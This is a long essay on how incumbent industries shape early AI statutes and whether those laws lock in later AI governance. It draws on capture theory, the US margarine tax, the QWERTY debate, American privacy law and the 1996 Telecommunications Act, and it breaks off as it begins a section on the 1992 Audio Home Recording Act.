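# How Incumbent Industries Shape Early AI Statutes, and Whether Those Statutes Fix Later AI Governance

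## How industries come to shape the rules for a new technology

Some of the earliest American laws on artificial intelligence began as requests from established industries. In March 2024 Tennessee enacted the ELVIS Act, which prohibits unauthorised imitation of a person's voice. Nashville's music industry backed the act, which was among the first US statutes aimed at generative AI, software that produces text, pictures or sound on request. Carmakers, insurers, banks and licensed professions have since pressed legislators for their own AI rules or for exemptions from rules that apply to others.

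Firms and professions like these are incumbents, meaning they were already in the market when the new technology arrived. A law written for one trade, or for one use of a technology, is a sector statute. Many legislatures passed sector statutes on AI before they passed anything on the most capable general-purpose models. If these early laws determine which concepts, agencies and legal tools governments later apply to those models, then what a record company wanted in 2024 matters well outside music. Whether they do depends partly on how an industry gets a law passed, and on how to distinguish a law that serves the public from one that serves whoever asked for it. Social scientists have debated both questions for more than fifty years, mostly in work on regulatory capture, in which rules are made or applied to serve an industry at the public's expense.

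### Why small groups get their way

The usual starting point is *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the American economist Mancur Olson. Suppose a rule costs 100 million people one dollar each and gives ten firms $10 million each. The total loss equals the total gain, but the firms have a much stronger incentive to act. Even if a citizen's letter to a legislator had one chance in ten thousand of changing the outcome, writing it would be worth only a hundredth of a cent to that citizen. A firm can spend $1 million on lobbying and come out ahead if the money raises the chance of passage by more than ten percentage points, or by more than one point if the ten firms split the expense equally.

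Firms and citizens both face a free-rider problem, in which each member of a group would like the others to pay. Ten firms can solve it in a meeting, since everyone will notice who has not contributed, but a hundred million people cannot meet. Even if a rule costs citizens more in total than the firms gain, each citizen has little reason to oppose it. If the rule costs each citizen three dollars, a letter with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of stopping it is worth three hundredths of a cent to the person who writes it. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese points out that voters who have no reason to learn about a proposal cannot punish the politicians who backed it, so firms with large stakes often win, though some still fail.

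George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, built a theory of regulation on this asymmetry. He and Claire Friedland had earlier studied the regulation of electric utilities and found no evidence that it lowered prices for consumers (ProMarket, 2022). In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) argued that industries, as a rule, obtain regulation for themselves and benefit from the way governments design and run it.

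In Stigler's account, an industry can ask the state for four things: money, control over who may enter the trade, measures against rival products (butter producers, for example, wanted to suppress margarine) or in favour of complementary ones, and help in fixing prices. Money is often the least attractive, because existing firms have to share it with every newcomer. Stigler's example was the quota on oil imports, which cost American consumers about $5 billion a year when $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the refiners just as well.

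Stigler tested the theory on two sets of state laws. By the early 1930s every state limited the size and weight of trucks, which had begun to take freight from the railways. The railways' influence was clear in some states. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, and so did not compete with trains, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more. Across all the states, Stigler found that the limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where the average rail haul was longer (trucks beat trains mainly on short hauls, so these railways faced less competition), and where more of the highways had a good surface. All three effects were statistically significant. The last is weaker evidence for the theory, because legislators who only wanted to protect weak roads would also have allowed heavier trucks where the roads were better.

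The other test concerned occupational licences, for barbers, embalmers, veterinarians and others. Stigler expected states to license an occupation sooner if it had many members, and therefore votes, and if its members lived in large cities, where organising is easier. The results were weak. More than half of the estimates were not significant, and many of those had the wrong sign. When Stigler pooled the occupations, size made no detectable difference (a t-statistic of 0.59, where researchers usually look for about 2), while concentration in cities did (4.00). This fits Olson's account better than the idea that politicians respond to the number of voters. Veterinarians were the only occupation in the sample with a well-defined set of customers, livestock farmers, and states with a lot of livestock for their rural population licensed them later, which suggests that customers who can organise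 can resist licensing.

Stigler claimed only a "modicum" of support from the comparison between occupations. A later essay in ProMarket calls the analysis crude and the theory quickly overtaken by events. Stigler had noted that the federal airline board had not approved a new trunk carrier since 1938, but by the end of the 1970s Congress had voted to dismantle the board's controls. If the airlines had simply controlled their regulator, they should have been able to prevent that.

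### Politicians in the middle, and allies with clean hands

Sam Peltzman, also at Chicago, amended the theory in 1976. In Stigler's version, a politician more or less sells regulation to the highest bidder. In Peltzman's, a politician seeking re-election needs support from both producers and consumers. Raising a regulated price loses support among consumers but wins support from producers if it increases their profit. The politician raises the price until the support lost from a further increase would equal the support gained. Profit is still rising at that point, because otherwise a further increase would win no producer support to offset the loss among consumers. The price therefore settles below the one a monopolist would choose, and normally above the competitive one.

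A simple example shows why an industry that gets a law rarely gets all it wanted. Suppose buyers would take 100 units if the product were free, and one fewer for each dollar added to the price. Each unit costs $20 to make. Competition would bring the price down to $20 and leave no profit, while a monopolist would charge $60 and earn $1,600. Cutting the price from $60 to $59 would reduce the industry's profit by $1 and leave buyers $40.50 better off. Even a politician who owes the industry a great deal has little reason to refuse that trade. What the industry gets also changes when the other side becomes better organised.

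Peltzman later concluded that capture fits Stigler's own examples, trucking and occupational licensing, but that exceptions appeared quickly, most prominently environmental regulation (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022). AI laws include both kinds. A statute that reserves therapy for licensed humans resembles the barber licensing in Stigler's work, while a duty to test a model for dangerous capabilities is more like a pollution rule, where the classical theory is weakest.

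Stigler and Peltzman said little about people who sincerely support regulation. Bruce Yandle, another American economist, included them in 1983 with the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays because they thought Sunday drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, profited from the same laws because they had no legal competition that day. Even if the two groups never meet, the Baptists give politicians a respectable public reason for the law, and the bootleggers have the money and the motive to keep it in place.

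The R Street Institute, a think tank that prefers private governance to state regulation, applies the bootleggers-and-Baptists idea to AI. In its account, safety advocates are the Baptists, and large developers are the bootleggers because they can afford compliance costs that would put a smaller rival out of business. The institute grants that most of the advocates are probably sincere. Its evidence about the developers covers only their incentives, such as the pressure from falling prices and from rivals close behind the leaders. It names no statute that a developer obtained this way, so its claim about them is still only a hypothesis, though one worth testing.

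### What counts as proof

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that scholars and journalists allege capture far too freely, and they propose a standard of evidence. Anyone who alleges capture should first say what the public interest required, specifically enough that someone else could show the claim to be wrong. They should then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. Finally, they should show that the industry intended the shift and acted on that intention effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

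Influence alone is not capture, and neither is benefit. An industry may gain from a rule by accident, through an official's mistake, or because a good rule happened to suit it. Motive doesn't prove capture either. Carpenter and Moss compare it to a quarrel between a father and son shortly before the father's murder, which makes the son a suspect but doesn't prove his guilt. Wei, Ezell and colleagues also distinguish influence from capture for AI firms in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*

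Carpenter and Moss's best example of weak reasoning about capture is the use of an 1892 letter by Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer soon to be attorney general. Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, because it would come to share the railways' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but it shows only that one man with a stake in the matter expected capture. Carpenter and Moss think the airline board comes closest to meeting their standard, but they find the evidence of industry action incomplete even there. They admit that such a strict standard will miss real cases, and accept this because they think false alarms are the more common error.

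The hardest part of showing capture is identifying the public interest. Engstrom (2013) observes that any claim of capture depends on knowing what policy would have been without the industry. Carpenter, in ProMarket, describes one approach, which is to take the public interest from the statutes Congress has passed and ask whether an agency has strayed from them. This works for agencies but not for complaints about a statute itself, because a law cannot stray from its own text. Judging a sector statute requires an outside benchmark, such as whether a plainer rule would have addressed the stated danger at less cost.

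Carpenter and Moss refine the idea of capture in two ways that matter for AI. First, they treat it as a matter of degree. Capture is weak if the public is still better off with the rule than without it, and strong if the public would be better off scrapping the rule or replacing it entirely. Second, they describe "corrosive" capture, in which an industry gets a rule weakened or left unenforced. Stigler described firms that wanted more regulation to keep rivals out, but Carpenter and Moss think most modern accusations of capture concern firms that want less.

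### The margarine tax, 1886 to 1950

The federal tax on margarine is old enough that its full history can be traced, and it had both commercial and moral backing from the start. Margarine, or oleomargarine, was a French invention patented in 1869 as a cheap substitute for butter. Dairy farmers wanted protection from it and, dissatisfied with state restrictions, went to Congress in 1886. In the Congressional Record for that May, petitioners from Hartford, Vermont, and elsewhere ask for a tax of 10 cents a pound to save the dairy trade from ruin and protect butter buyers from fraud. The same petitioners thus filled both roles in Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" theory, in which some supporters of a regulation profit from it and others make the moral case for it.

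Opponents of the margarine bill also organised, though less. Pittsburgh trade unions called margarine a cheap and wholesome food and said that competition with butter was the only reason for the bill. Their protest also appears in the Congressional Record. According to Encyclopedia Dubuque, one congressman proposed a tax on chicken incubators to protect the American hen.

President Cleveland signed the act on August 2, 1886. Congress had settled on a tax of 2 cents a pound, a fifth of what the petitioners wanted and roughly the compromise that Peltzman's politician would make. The act also charged annual fees of $600 for manufacturers, $480 for wholesalers and $48 for retailers, and set packaging and labelling rules. The Commissioner of Internal Revenue enforced it with the help of a chemist and a microscopist. According to the National Archives' *I Can’t Believe It’s Not Oleomargarine* (2015),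 even customers who knowingly bought unstamped margarine risked a fine.

Two parts of the case for regulatory capture, the dairy industry's intent and its actions, are easy to show. The petitions state the commercial purpose, and Senator Miller, who introduced the margarine bill, told the Senate that its aim was to control manufacture, not to raise revenue. There is less evidence that the industry's pressure caused the law to pass, but a comparison with other foods is useful. Dupré (1999), in *If It's Yellow, It Must Be Butter*, notes that margarine was the first domestic food the federal government regulated, and Congress passed no general food and drug law until 1906. Many other foods were adulterated in the 1880s, but few had a rival with so many farmers behind it.

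Early margarine law is hard to assess because it also served a real public interest in preventing fraud. The 1901 Senate committee report *Oleomargarine and Other Imitation Dairy Products* found that shops were still selling margarine as butter and at butter's price. The committee's remedy became law in 1902, when Congress cut the tax on uncoloured margarine to a quarter of a cent and raised it to 10 cents on margarine coloured to look like butter. This discouraged counterfeits, but it also pushed manufacturers to sell margarine that looked like lard. Labelling alone would have dealt with most of the deception without taxing honest buyers, so the early law is fairly described as weak capture, meaning that it gave the public genuine protection but also subsidised dairying.

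By the 1940s, preventing fraud no longer justified the federal tax on margarine. The Senate Finance Committee's *Repealing the Taxes on Oleomargarine* (1949) noted that the Federal Trade Commission could already act against margarine passed off as butter, and that the general food and drug law already covered adulteration and false labels in interstate trade. The committee proposed labelling rules to cover the remaining gaps, which were restaurants and margarine sold in the state that produced it. The tax had no remaining purpose except to suppress margarine sales. Companies had meanwhile begun selling white margarine with food colouring for customers to mix in themselves.

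Congress repealed the federal margarine tax only after farmers' interests changed. Margarine makers had begun to use more American crops, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Tax Reform with a Side of Margarine* explains that Midwestern members who represented soybean growers as well as dairymen stopped voting as a bloc. Most of the public already supported repeal. Gallup's *Americans Favored Margarine Tax Repeal* reports that 69% of Americans favoured it in 1948. President Truman signed the repeal on March 16, 1950, and it took effect on July 1, sixty-four years after the tax began.

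Some margarine rules outlasted the federal tax. According to Time's *Butter Fingers*, sixteen states still banned yellow margarine and six still taxed it, and restaurants that served it had to identify it or cut it into triangles. The legal definition of butter lasted longest. *How the Fight Against “Bogus Butter” Changed the World* (2020), by the National Milk Producers Federation, a dairy lobby, calls it the only legal food standard set by Congress itself and credits the 1886 act with preparing the way for modern food-safety law. The federation has an obvious interest in that reading.

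### Three kinds of industry

The margarine story does not quite fit the textbook definition of capture, because the regulated industry was the margarine makers rather than the dairy farmers. Carpenter and Moss's definition allows for this, since any other interest can take the place of the regulated industry. But whether an industry is the one being regulated affects what it asks for. An industry's aims for AI law depend mostly on whether it is threatened by AI, uses AI, or sells AI.

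Industries that AI threatens are in a similar position to the butter producers. Recording artists and their labels face competition from synthetic voices, and therapists face competition from chatbots. A strict rule burdens them little, because someone else has to comply with it. They tend to ask for property rights in what the machine copies, or for a requirement that a licensed human do the work. They also have the easiest moral case to make, since people understand that theft and unqualified treatment are wrong without a technical explanation. Their main obstacle is the strength of their opponents.

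Insurers, banks, hospitals and employers often buy the AI they use from other companies, and they want it cheap. Rules about automated decisions apply to them directly, so they have reason to seek narrow duties, a carve-out (an exemption for a named industry or use), or supervision by the regulator they already know. They would also like the developer to carry the liability. These industries would be the first place to look for the corrosive kind of capture, but it is also hardest to diagnose there, because a bank that already answers to examiners may have a good argument that a second set of rules adds nothing.

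Builders, the firms that develop the models, have different interests depending on their size. Suppose a law requires a safety audit that costs $5 million. A developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on the audit, while a start-up with $10 million would spend half. The large firm may therefore tolerate or even welcome a rule that its small competitors fear, as in the bootlegger story. But large firms would still rather not pay the $5 million, and they sell everywhere, so a single light national rule usually suits them better than fifty different ones. Builders and deployers both want to keep total obligations low, but each wants the other to bear whatever obligations remain.

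Firms can change positions, and some hold more than one. A carmaker that develops its own driving software both builds and deploys AI, while the professional driver whom that software might replace is in the same position as the therapists. A record company that licenses its catalogue to an AI developer begins to earn money from something it lobbied against, as the Midwest did once margarine was made with its soybeans.

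## When an early law constrains later ones, and how to tell

When Congress repealed the margarine tax in 1950, it left the legal definition of butter in place. Social scientists use two ideas from the economics of technology to explain why some early rules survive and others disappear. Path dependence means that an early choice makes some later choices easier and others harder, so the outcome depends on history as well as present conditions. Lock-in is the strong form of path dependence, in which an early choice persists despite a better alternative because switching is too difficult or expensive. A law's age does not prove either one, since the law may have lasted because it works or because the people who wanted it still pay lobbyists to defend it.

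### Arthur's model

Most later writers start from a model in the economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), in which people choose between two technologies that both improve as more people adopt them.

Buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and each permanently adopts whichever technology, A or B, is worth more to them when they arrive. Before anyone has adopted either, half the buyers value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half value B at 10 and A at 8. Each adopter of a technology adds 0.5 to its value for all later buyers, because its makers learn from experience and more people know how to repair it.

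Suppose seven buyers have chosen A, three have chosen B, and the next buyer prefers B. To this buyer, B is worth 10 plus 1.5 for its three adopters, and A is worth 8 plus 3.5 for its seven. Both total 11.5, so the buyer has no reason to choose one over the other. If A had eight adopters, it would be worth 12 to B's 11.5, and the buyer would choose A despite preferring B. That would lengthen A's lead, so the next buyer who prefers B would do the same. Once either technology leads by more than four adopters, every later buyer chooses it.

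Until then the lead wanders at random, like a gambler's winnings at coin-tossing. It eventually crosses one of the two limits, but nobody can know beforehand which. With these numbers, crossing a limit takes about twenty buyers on average, so the order in which the first few happen to arrive can determine what millions of later buyers choose. If adoption made each technology less valuable, for example by using up a scarce material, new buyers would keep choosing whichever was behind, and the market would split about evenly regardless of the order in which they arrived.

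Timing also affects how large a subsidy a government needs. At the start, a subsidy of slightly more than 2 on B would win over even the buyers who prefer A. After thirty people have taken A and ten have taken B, a buyer who prefers A gets 25 from A and 13 from B, so the subsidy has to exceed 12. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) concluded that small subsidies to the losing technology achieve nothing after lock-in, while large ones can drive out the winner.

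The better technology does not always win, either. Suppose all buyers are alike, A is worth 10 and gains 0.1 with each adopter, and B is worth 8 and gains 0.5. The first buyer takes A, which makes A more attractive to the next, so nobody ever tries B. After a hundred buyers A is worth 20, while B would have been worth 58 if they had all chosen it. But Arthur noted that the two technologies can share the market if these gains run out.

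### The keyboard dispute

The standard real-world example is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the economic historian Paul David (1985) traced it to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged the keys of an early typewriter to stop its typebars from jamming. Sholes's partner placed the manufacturing rights with Remington in 1873. Typewriter sales stayed low, and at the start of the 1880s the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Competitors soon had machines without typebars, which could not jam in that way, and some put ten very common letters in the home row.

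In David's account, QWERTY won because of touch typing, which typists learned from the late 1880s on Remington's layout. An office that bought a QWERTY machine could then find trained typists more easily, and a beginner who learned QWERTY could find more offices to work in. It was cheaper for makers to change their keyboards than for typists to relearn, so between 1895 and 1905 the main producers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY too. David argued that the industry had settled on the wrong layout, and cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s with the keyboard patented by August Dvorak. They suggested that retraining typists paid for itself within ten days.

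The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis eventually found a copy of the Navy report at the headquarters of a group that promoted the Dvorak keyboard, and they described its flaws in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996). In the report, fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak became 75% faster, while eighteen who practised more on QWERTY became 28% faster. But the report measured the Dvorak group's gain from its first test to its last, and the QWERTY group's gain from the average of its first four tests to the average of its last four. Averaging the first four tests by itself cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the keyboard's patent, was the Navy's leading expert on such studies, and a later investigator, Earle Strong, reported that Dvorak had run the experiment.

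Strong ran a more careful test for the federal government in the 1950s. Ten typists needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the Dvorak layout. As they continued training, they improved more slowly than ten matched typists practising on QWERTY. This refutes the ten-day claim, but it is weaker evidence against path dependence, because Strong tested whether an office should retrain people who already knew QWERTY, and David's explanation also relies on retraining being expensive. Strong did not test whether beginners would do better on Dvorak. Liebowitz and Margolis cite studies of hand and finger movements that put the difference between the layouts at a few per cent, which makes QWERTY a poor example of a costly mistake.

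In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis observe that a durable early choice may do no harm. It may also turn out badly for reasons nobody could have known at the time, which they don't count as inefficient. To prove a market failure, they argue, a critic must show that people could have avoided the mistake, then or later, by some feasible arrangement, and they think such cases are hard to find. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for them in the laboratory in 2009 by giving people repeated choices between products. According to Jane Takes on History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), they found no case in which people stayed with the inferior product.

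However, the sceptics limit their claim to private markets. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) found no empirical support for inferior lock-in there, but wrote that "In nonmarket contexts less is known," and legislation is a nonmarket context.

### Why a statute is harder to leave than a keyboard

Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, argued that politics is especially prone to the self-reinforcing process in Arthur's model. People have to act together to change a policy, so a company that dislikes a statute cannot replace it on its own the way a typist who dislikes QWERTY can buy another keyboard. Constitutions make formal rules hard to alter, and whoever gains authority can use it to gain more. People often can't tell whether a policy has failed, so bad results don't discredit it as quickly as falling sales discredit a product.

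Pierson uses "path dependence" only where each step in one direction makes another step in that direction more likely. It isn't enough that the past affected the present, which is true of every law. An urn containing one red ball and one black ball illustrates the definition. Someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red next rises from a half to two thirds. Once the urn holds a thousand balls, a single draw changes the proportions by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

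In *Path Dependence in the Law*, a 2001 article about courts that follow precedent, the legal scholar Oona Hathaway identifies three strands of path dependence theory. Increasing returns comes from economics, and an evolutionary strand comes from biology. The third, sequencing, comes from rational choice theory and concerns the order in which people make decisions, which can matter even if no cost rises over time.

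The effect of sequence is easiest to see in a vote, where the same legislators with the same opinions can enact different laws depending on which options they compare first. Suppose three equal blocs in a legislature are choosing between a general law, a law for one trade, and no law. The first bloc prefers the general law, then the trade law, then no law. The second prefers the trade law, then no law, then the general law. The third, a business bloc, prefers no law, but would rather have a law that applies to everybody than one for a single trade. If the legislature first votes between the general law and no law, no law wins, but then loses to the trade law. If it first votes between the trade law and no law, the trade law wins, but then loses to the general law.

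When a law becomes more costly to change over time, it is because the law has given some people something to lose. Suppose a company has spent $2 million to comply with a rule, and a better rule would save it $300,000 a year but cost another $2 million to adopt. If the company looks five years ahead, it would save $1.5 million by switching and pay $2 million, so it defends the old rule. A newcomer that must spend $2 million in either case would prefer the new one. Liebowitz and Margolis would not call the established company's choice inefficient, because the cost of switching is real. Compliance costs are therefore weak evidence that a law should be replaced, even though they explain well why it persists.

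Agencies also make an early law harder to replace. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, compared an organisation's essential information channels and codes to durable machinery. An agency that has enforced a product-safety law for ten years has forms, databases and inspectors suited to products, and its staff will tend to see a new technology as another product. Drafters also save time and reduce legal risk by copying a definition that courts have already interpreted, and each copy makes the original harder to change. In *Path Dependence and Legal Development*, Bell argues that the scope for changing a rule depends largely on how many other parts of the law rely on it.

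The remaining mechanism is policy feedback, in which a law creates or strengthens the groups that later defend and extend it. A licensing statute, for instance, gives a loose collection of practitioners a board, a membership list and a shared source of income to protect. The small, easily organised groups that Olson describes may have been brought together by an earlier law.

### Laws that change without looking different, and how long laws last

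A law's effect can change while its wording stays the same for decades, so checking only whether a statute is still in force will miss these changes. *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010), by the political scientists James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen, describes several ways this happens. In layering, legislators add new rules around the old one without changing it. In drift, a rule covers less and less of the problem because nobody updates it as the world changes. In conversion, officials or courts put an old rule to a new use. Mahoney and Thelen expect layering where opponents can block repeal and the text leaves little room for interpretation, drift where opponents are strong and the text is loose, and conversion where opponents are weak and the text is loose.

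Political scientists' estimates of how often laws, programmes and agencies survive depend heavily on when the count begins. Herbert Kaufman (1976) found that 148 of 175 federal organisations that existed in 1923, about 85%, still existed in 1973. David Lewis (2002) found that 62% of agencies created after 1946 had gone by 1997. Kaufman's organisations had already survived to 1923, some of them for a very long time, while Lewis followed agencies from their creation, and new agencies are much more fragile than old ones.

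Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell (2010) tracked every federal domestic programme established between 1971 and 2003. Programmes were more likely to die when the party make-up of Congress had moved away from that of the Congress that created them. Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan (2008) found that political conditions when a major federal law was enacted helped to predict how soon Congress amended it. Both findings are consistent with path dependence, but they also show politicians undoing earlier decisions when they have the votes. Neither study can detect lock-in by itself, since a programme may survive simply because it is good.

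### Fifty years of American privacy law

American privacy law provides a longer test. In 1974 Senator Sam Ervin introduced a bill that would have covered private companies as well as the government and set up a federal privacy board. The Privacy Act that Congress passed at the end of that year covered only federal agencies and left the question of the private sector to a study commission. In 1977 the commission advised against a single law for every industry.

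Congress then passed privacy laws one industry at a time, usually after a scandal or as part of a larger bill. The video rental law followed a newspaper's publication of Supreme Court nominee Robert Bork's rental history. The health privacy rules came from a health insurance law, and the financial privacy rules came from a law that let banks, insurers and securities firms merge.

| Law | Whom it binds | An example of what it leaves out |
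|---|---|---|
| Privacy Act, 1974 | Federal agencies | Companies |
| Video Privacy Protection Act, 1988 | Businesses that rent, sell or deliver videos | Bookshops |
| Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, 1996 | Insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and their contractors | Most health and fitness apps |
| Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, 1998 | Online services aimed at, or knowingly used by, children under 13 | Teenagers |
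| Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, 1999 | Financial institutions | Most shops |

These laws have lasted, but their role has changed. The health law still protects what a patient tells a doctor, but it does not cover some apps to which patients now give the same information. A federal judge held in 2012 that the video law, written for cassette rentals, could apply to the streaming service Hulu, and users have since sued many websites that merely host video clips. States have added general consumer privacy laws, starting with California's in 2018. By the end of 2024 about twenty states had such laws, but Congress had passed none.

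The strongest evidence that early choices obstructed later ones comes from 2022. A House committee approved a general privacy bill that year by 53 votes to 2, but the bill never reached the floor. It would have preempted, or overridden, most state privacy laws. California's politicians objected, as did the state's privacy agency, which voters had created two years earlier. This is an example of policy feedback, because the agency was set up partly because Congress had not acted, and it then helped to stop the federal bill. A similar bill stalled in 2024.

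Even so, the Privacy Act itself may have caused little of this. Business groups opposed a general law in 1974 and kept opposing strict versions, and the parties still disagreed in 2022 about whether individuals should be able to sue. Continued lobbying can explain the missing statute about as well as lock-in can. The sector laws did also let companies argue that their own industry already had rules.

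European countries started with general data laws. Sweden passed a national law in 1973, and France followed in 1978. The European Union adopted a directive covering all sectors in 1995 and replaced it with the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018. The French law barred certain decisions about people from being based on automated processing alone. The 1995 directive included a version of that rule, and so does the regulation, which now applies it to AI systems that nobody had in mind in 1978. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority used the regulation to stop OpenAI from processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT went offline there for about a month. No American privacy regulator had comparable authority over every industry, but the Federal Trade Commission did investigate OpenAI that year under its much older general power over unfair and deceptive business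 practices.

Europe's path was as hard to change as America's, but it started from a broader text. An early law's breadth may therefore matter more than its date.

### Whether to legislate early

By February 2026, members of Congress had introduced more than 300 AI bills and state legislators about 1,200, according to Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026). Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at Nebraska, thinks most such efforts are a mistake. In *Law Proofing the Future*, he argues that legislators react to new technologies with wonder and then fear, and that the laws they write out of fear help established firms. One example is a Mississippi law requiring social media services to check users' ages, which led the small network Bluesky to leave the state.

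Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, call statutes "sticky" because companies reorganise around them and compliance departments become a constituency. A large state can also spread its mistakes to other states. When California set a flammability standard for furniture, manufacturers adopted it nationwide, which spread the use of potentially toxic flame retardants. Dickinson and Frazier also criticise bills that define dangerous AI models by the computing power used to train them, because ordinary models will soon exceed the threshold. If legislators must act, they want statutes to expire unless renewed, take effect only when an agency has the expertise to enforce them, and undergo scheduled review. They doubt that politicians will accept such terms, so they prefer to leave most AI governance to judges applying old principles of negligence, defamation and product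 liability.

Judges are also subject to path dependence, though, because they follow precedent, as Hathaway's article discusses. An early ruling on whether a chatbot is a product or a service could bind later courts as firmly as a definition in a statute. Dickinson and Frazier also choose examples of bad rules that lasted and do not compare them with cases in which legislators waited and harm followed, so their evidence cannot show which error is more common. California eventually revised the furniture rule in 2013 so that makers could meet it without the chemicals. A year earlier, the *Chicago Tribune* had reported that the chemicals' manufacturers were paying for a supposed citizens' group to defend the chemicals, which suggests that lobbying had helped to keep them in use.

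Waiting to regulate can also entrench an industry. In *Regulating AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research chapter, Callander (2025), an economist at Stanford's business school, describes a race in which officials learn what a technology does by watching people use it, while the industry gains political power as use grows. Suppose officials need five years to find the best rule, but the industry can block any rule after four. Waiting for the best rule would leave them with none, while acting in the third year would give them a rough rule that may be wrong.

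Callander argues, without a formal model, that an industry's power depends on how many votes it can influence, where those votes are, how much money it has and how much the public likes it. The first firms in the market are therefore also the first in politics, and they can lobby for technical standards that suit their own products. Later entrants see this and imitate the leaders' technology so that nobody can turn such standards against them, which leaves other approaches untried. Callander thinks this political lock-in has no redeeming feature, unlike the lock-in Arthur described, where buyers gained something from joining the majority. The chapter's evidence is thin and comes mainly from the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political donor of the 2024 American elections. Callander's main remedy is to give one agency authority over AI before the industry grows strong, and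 to consider carefully whether lawyers, economists or engineers should run it.

Both sides rely on the same theory of interest groups. Dickinson cites Olson and Stigler to warn that firms will shape an early statute, and Callander cites Olson to warn that they will prevent a late one. But Callander considers only the policymaker and the new industry. Record companies, doctors and carmakers had members, money and public sympathy long before generative AI arrived. If legislators act before AI developers have organised, the best-organised groups lobbying them may well be the industries that AI threatens.

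### What Congress wrote in 1996

Congress passed the Telecommunications Act of 1996 in the middle of a technological change. The act revised a 1934 law that had treated telephones, broadcasting and cable television as separate businesses. Digital networks could carry all three, so Congress let each kind of company enter the others' markets and gave the Federal Communications Commission power to open bottlenecks, such as the local telephone line. The commission followed with more than a hundred rulemakings and other actions, but big firms still won. Brookings recounts that much of the old AT&T, which an antitrust suit had broken up in the 1980s, came back together through mergers.

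Brookings concludes that AI legislators should regulate what powerful firms do and leave technical specifics alone. It proposes an expert agency that would first guarantee rivals fair access to computing power and models, then address safety and civil rights. The history casts some doubt on that advice, since the 1996 act also focused on competition and still ended in consolidation. Brookings, which receives donations from Google, Meta and Microsoft, responds that competition policy needs constant vigilance.

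The act was also less neutral about technology than this account suggests. It separated a "telecommunications service", whose providers must serve all customers on fair terms, from an "information service", whose providers have few such duties. Congress had dial-up internet in mind, and the text did not settle where broadband belonged. The Federal Communications Commission called cable broadband an information service in 2002. It moved broadband into the stricter category in 2015, reversed that in 2017, and restored the stricter category in 2024. A federal appeals court ruled in January 2025 that broadband was an information service. For more than twenty years, officials debating how internet providers should behave had to argue over which of two 1996 definitions applied.

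One provision of the act, Section 230, did address the emerging internet, although Brookings writes that the act did not. It protects websites from most liability for what their users post, but it leaves out copyright, which Congress dealt with two years later in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Legislators were thinking of message boards, and courts later applied the protection to social networks with billions of users. Companies built businesses that relied on it and defended it, and in three decades Congress has narrowed it significantly only once, in 2018, for sex trafficking. It is still disputed whether Section 230 covers text that an AI system writes. The provision is a clearer case of policy feedback than the rest of the act, because the industry that now defends it barely existed when Congress passed it.

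### Four questions for any early statute

The keyboard, privacy and telephone cases suggest how to examine an early AI law. It helps to ask first whether each provision persisted, rather than the whole act, since the margarine tax and the definition of butter had different fates. Changes in scope matter as much as changes in text, as with the video law, which kept most of its wording while courts greatly widened its reach.

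The next test is whether the later law copied the earlier one. Two legislatures that face the same problem may write similar rules independently, so a resemblance is weak evidence of copying. A shared definition, a shared unusual phrase or a drafter's own statement is stronger evidence. The European rule on automated decisions clearly meets this test, since it appears in successive texts from 1978 onwards.

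Establishing that an early law foreclosed an alternative is harder. It requires identifying the alternative, showing that it had real support, and showing that the early law contributed to its defeat. The federal privacy bill of 2022 won 53 votes in committee, and California's existing law was one reason it failed. By contrast, nobody has shown that a general privacy law would have passed in the 1980s if Congress had done nothing in 1974.

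Finally, good fit or continued lobbying might explain the same facts. Good fit is the better explanation if people who never had the early rule choose it anyway. Liebowitz and Margolis use this argument for QWERTY, which spread with small changes to countries that had few American-trained typists. One test for lobbying is whether the provision survived after its original sponsors lost interest. The margarine tax fell soon after Midwestern farmers began to sell soybeans to margarine makers, so it had probably depended on those farmers' support. A provision that outlives its sponsors' interest is better evidence of path dependence, particularly if its new defenders owe their position to the law.

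## The record companies and digital tape: the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992

In 1987 American record companies asked Congress to control digital audio tape (DAT) recorders, which hardly anyone in the country owned. DAT was a new Japanese cassette format that stored music as numbers. Ordinary cassettes add hiss each time someone copies them, so a copy of a copy sounds worse than the original. A DAT recorder could copy the numbers exactly, so a tenth-generation copy would sound like the first. The record companies already blamed home taping for nearly $1 billion a year in lost sales, and they expected the new machines to increase the loss.

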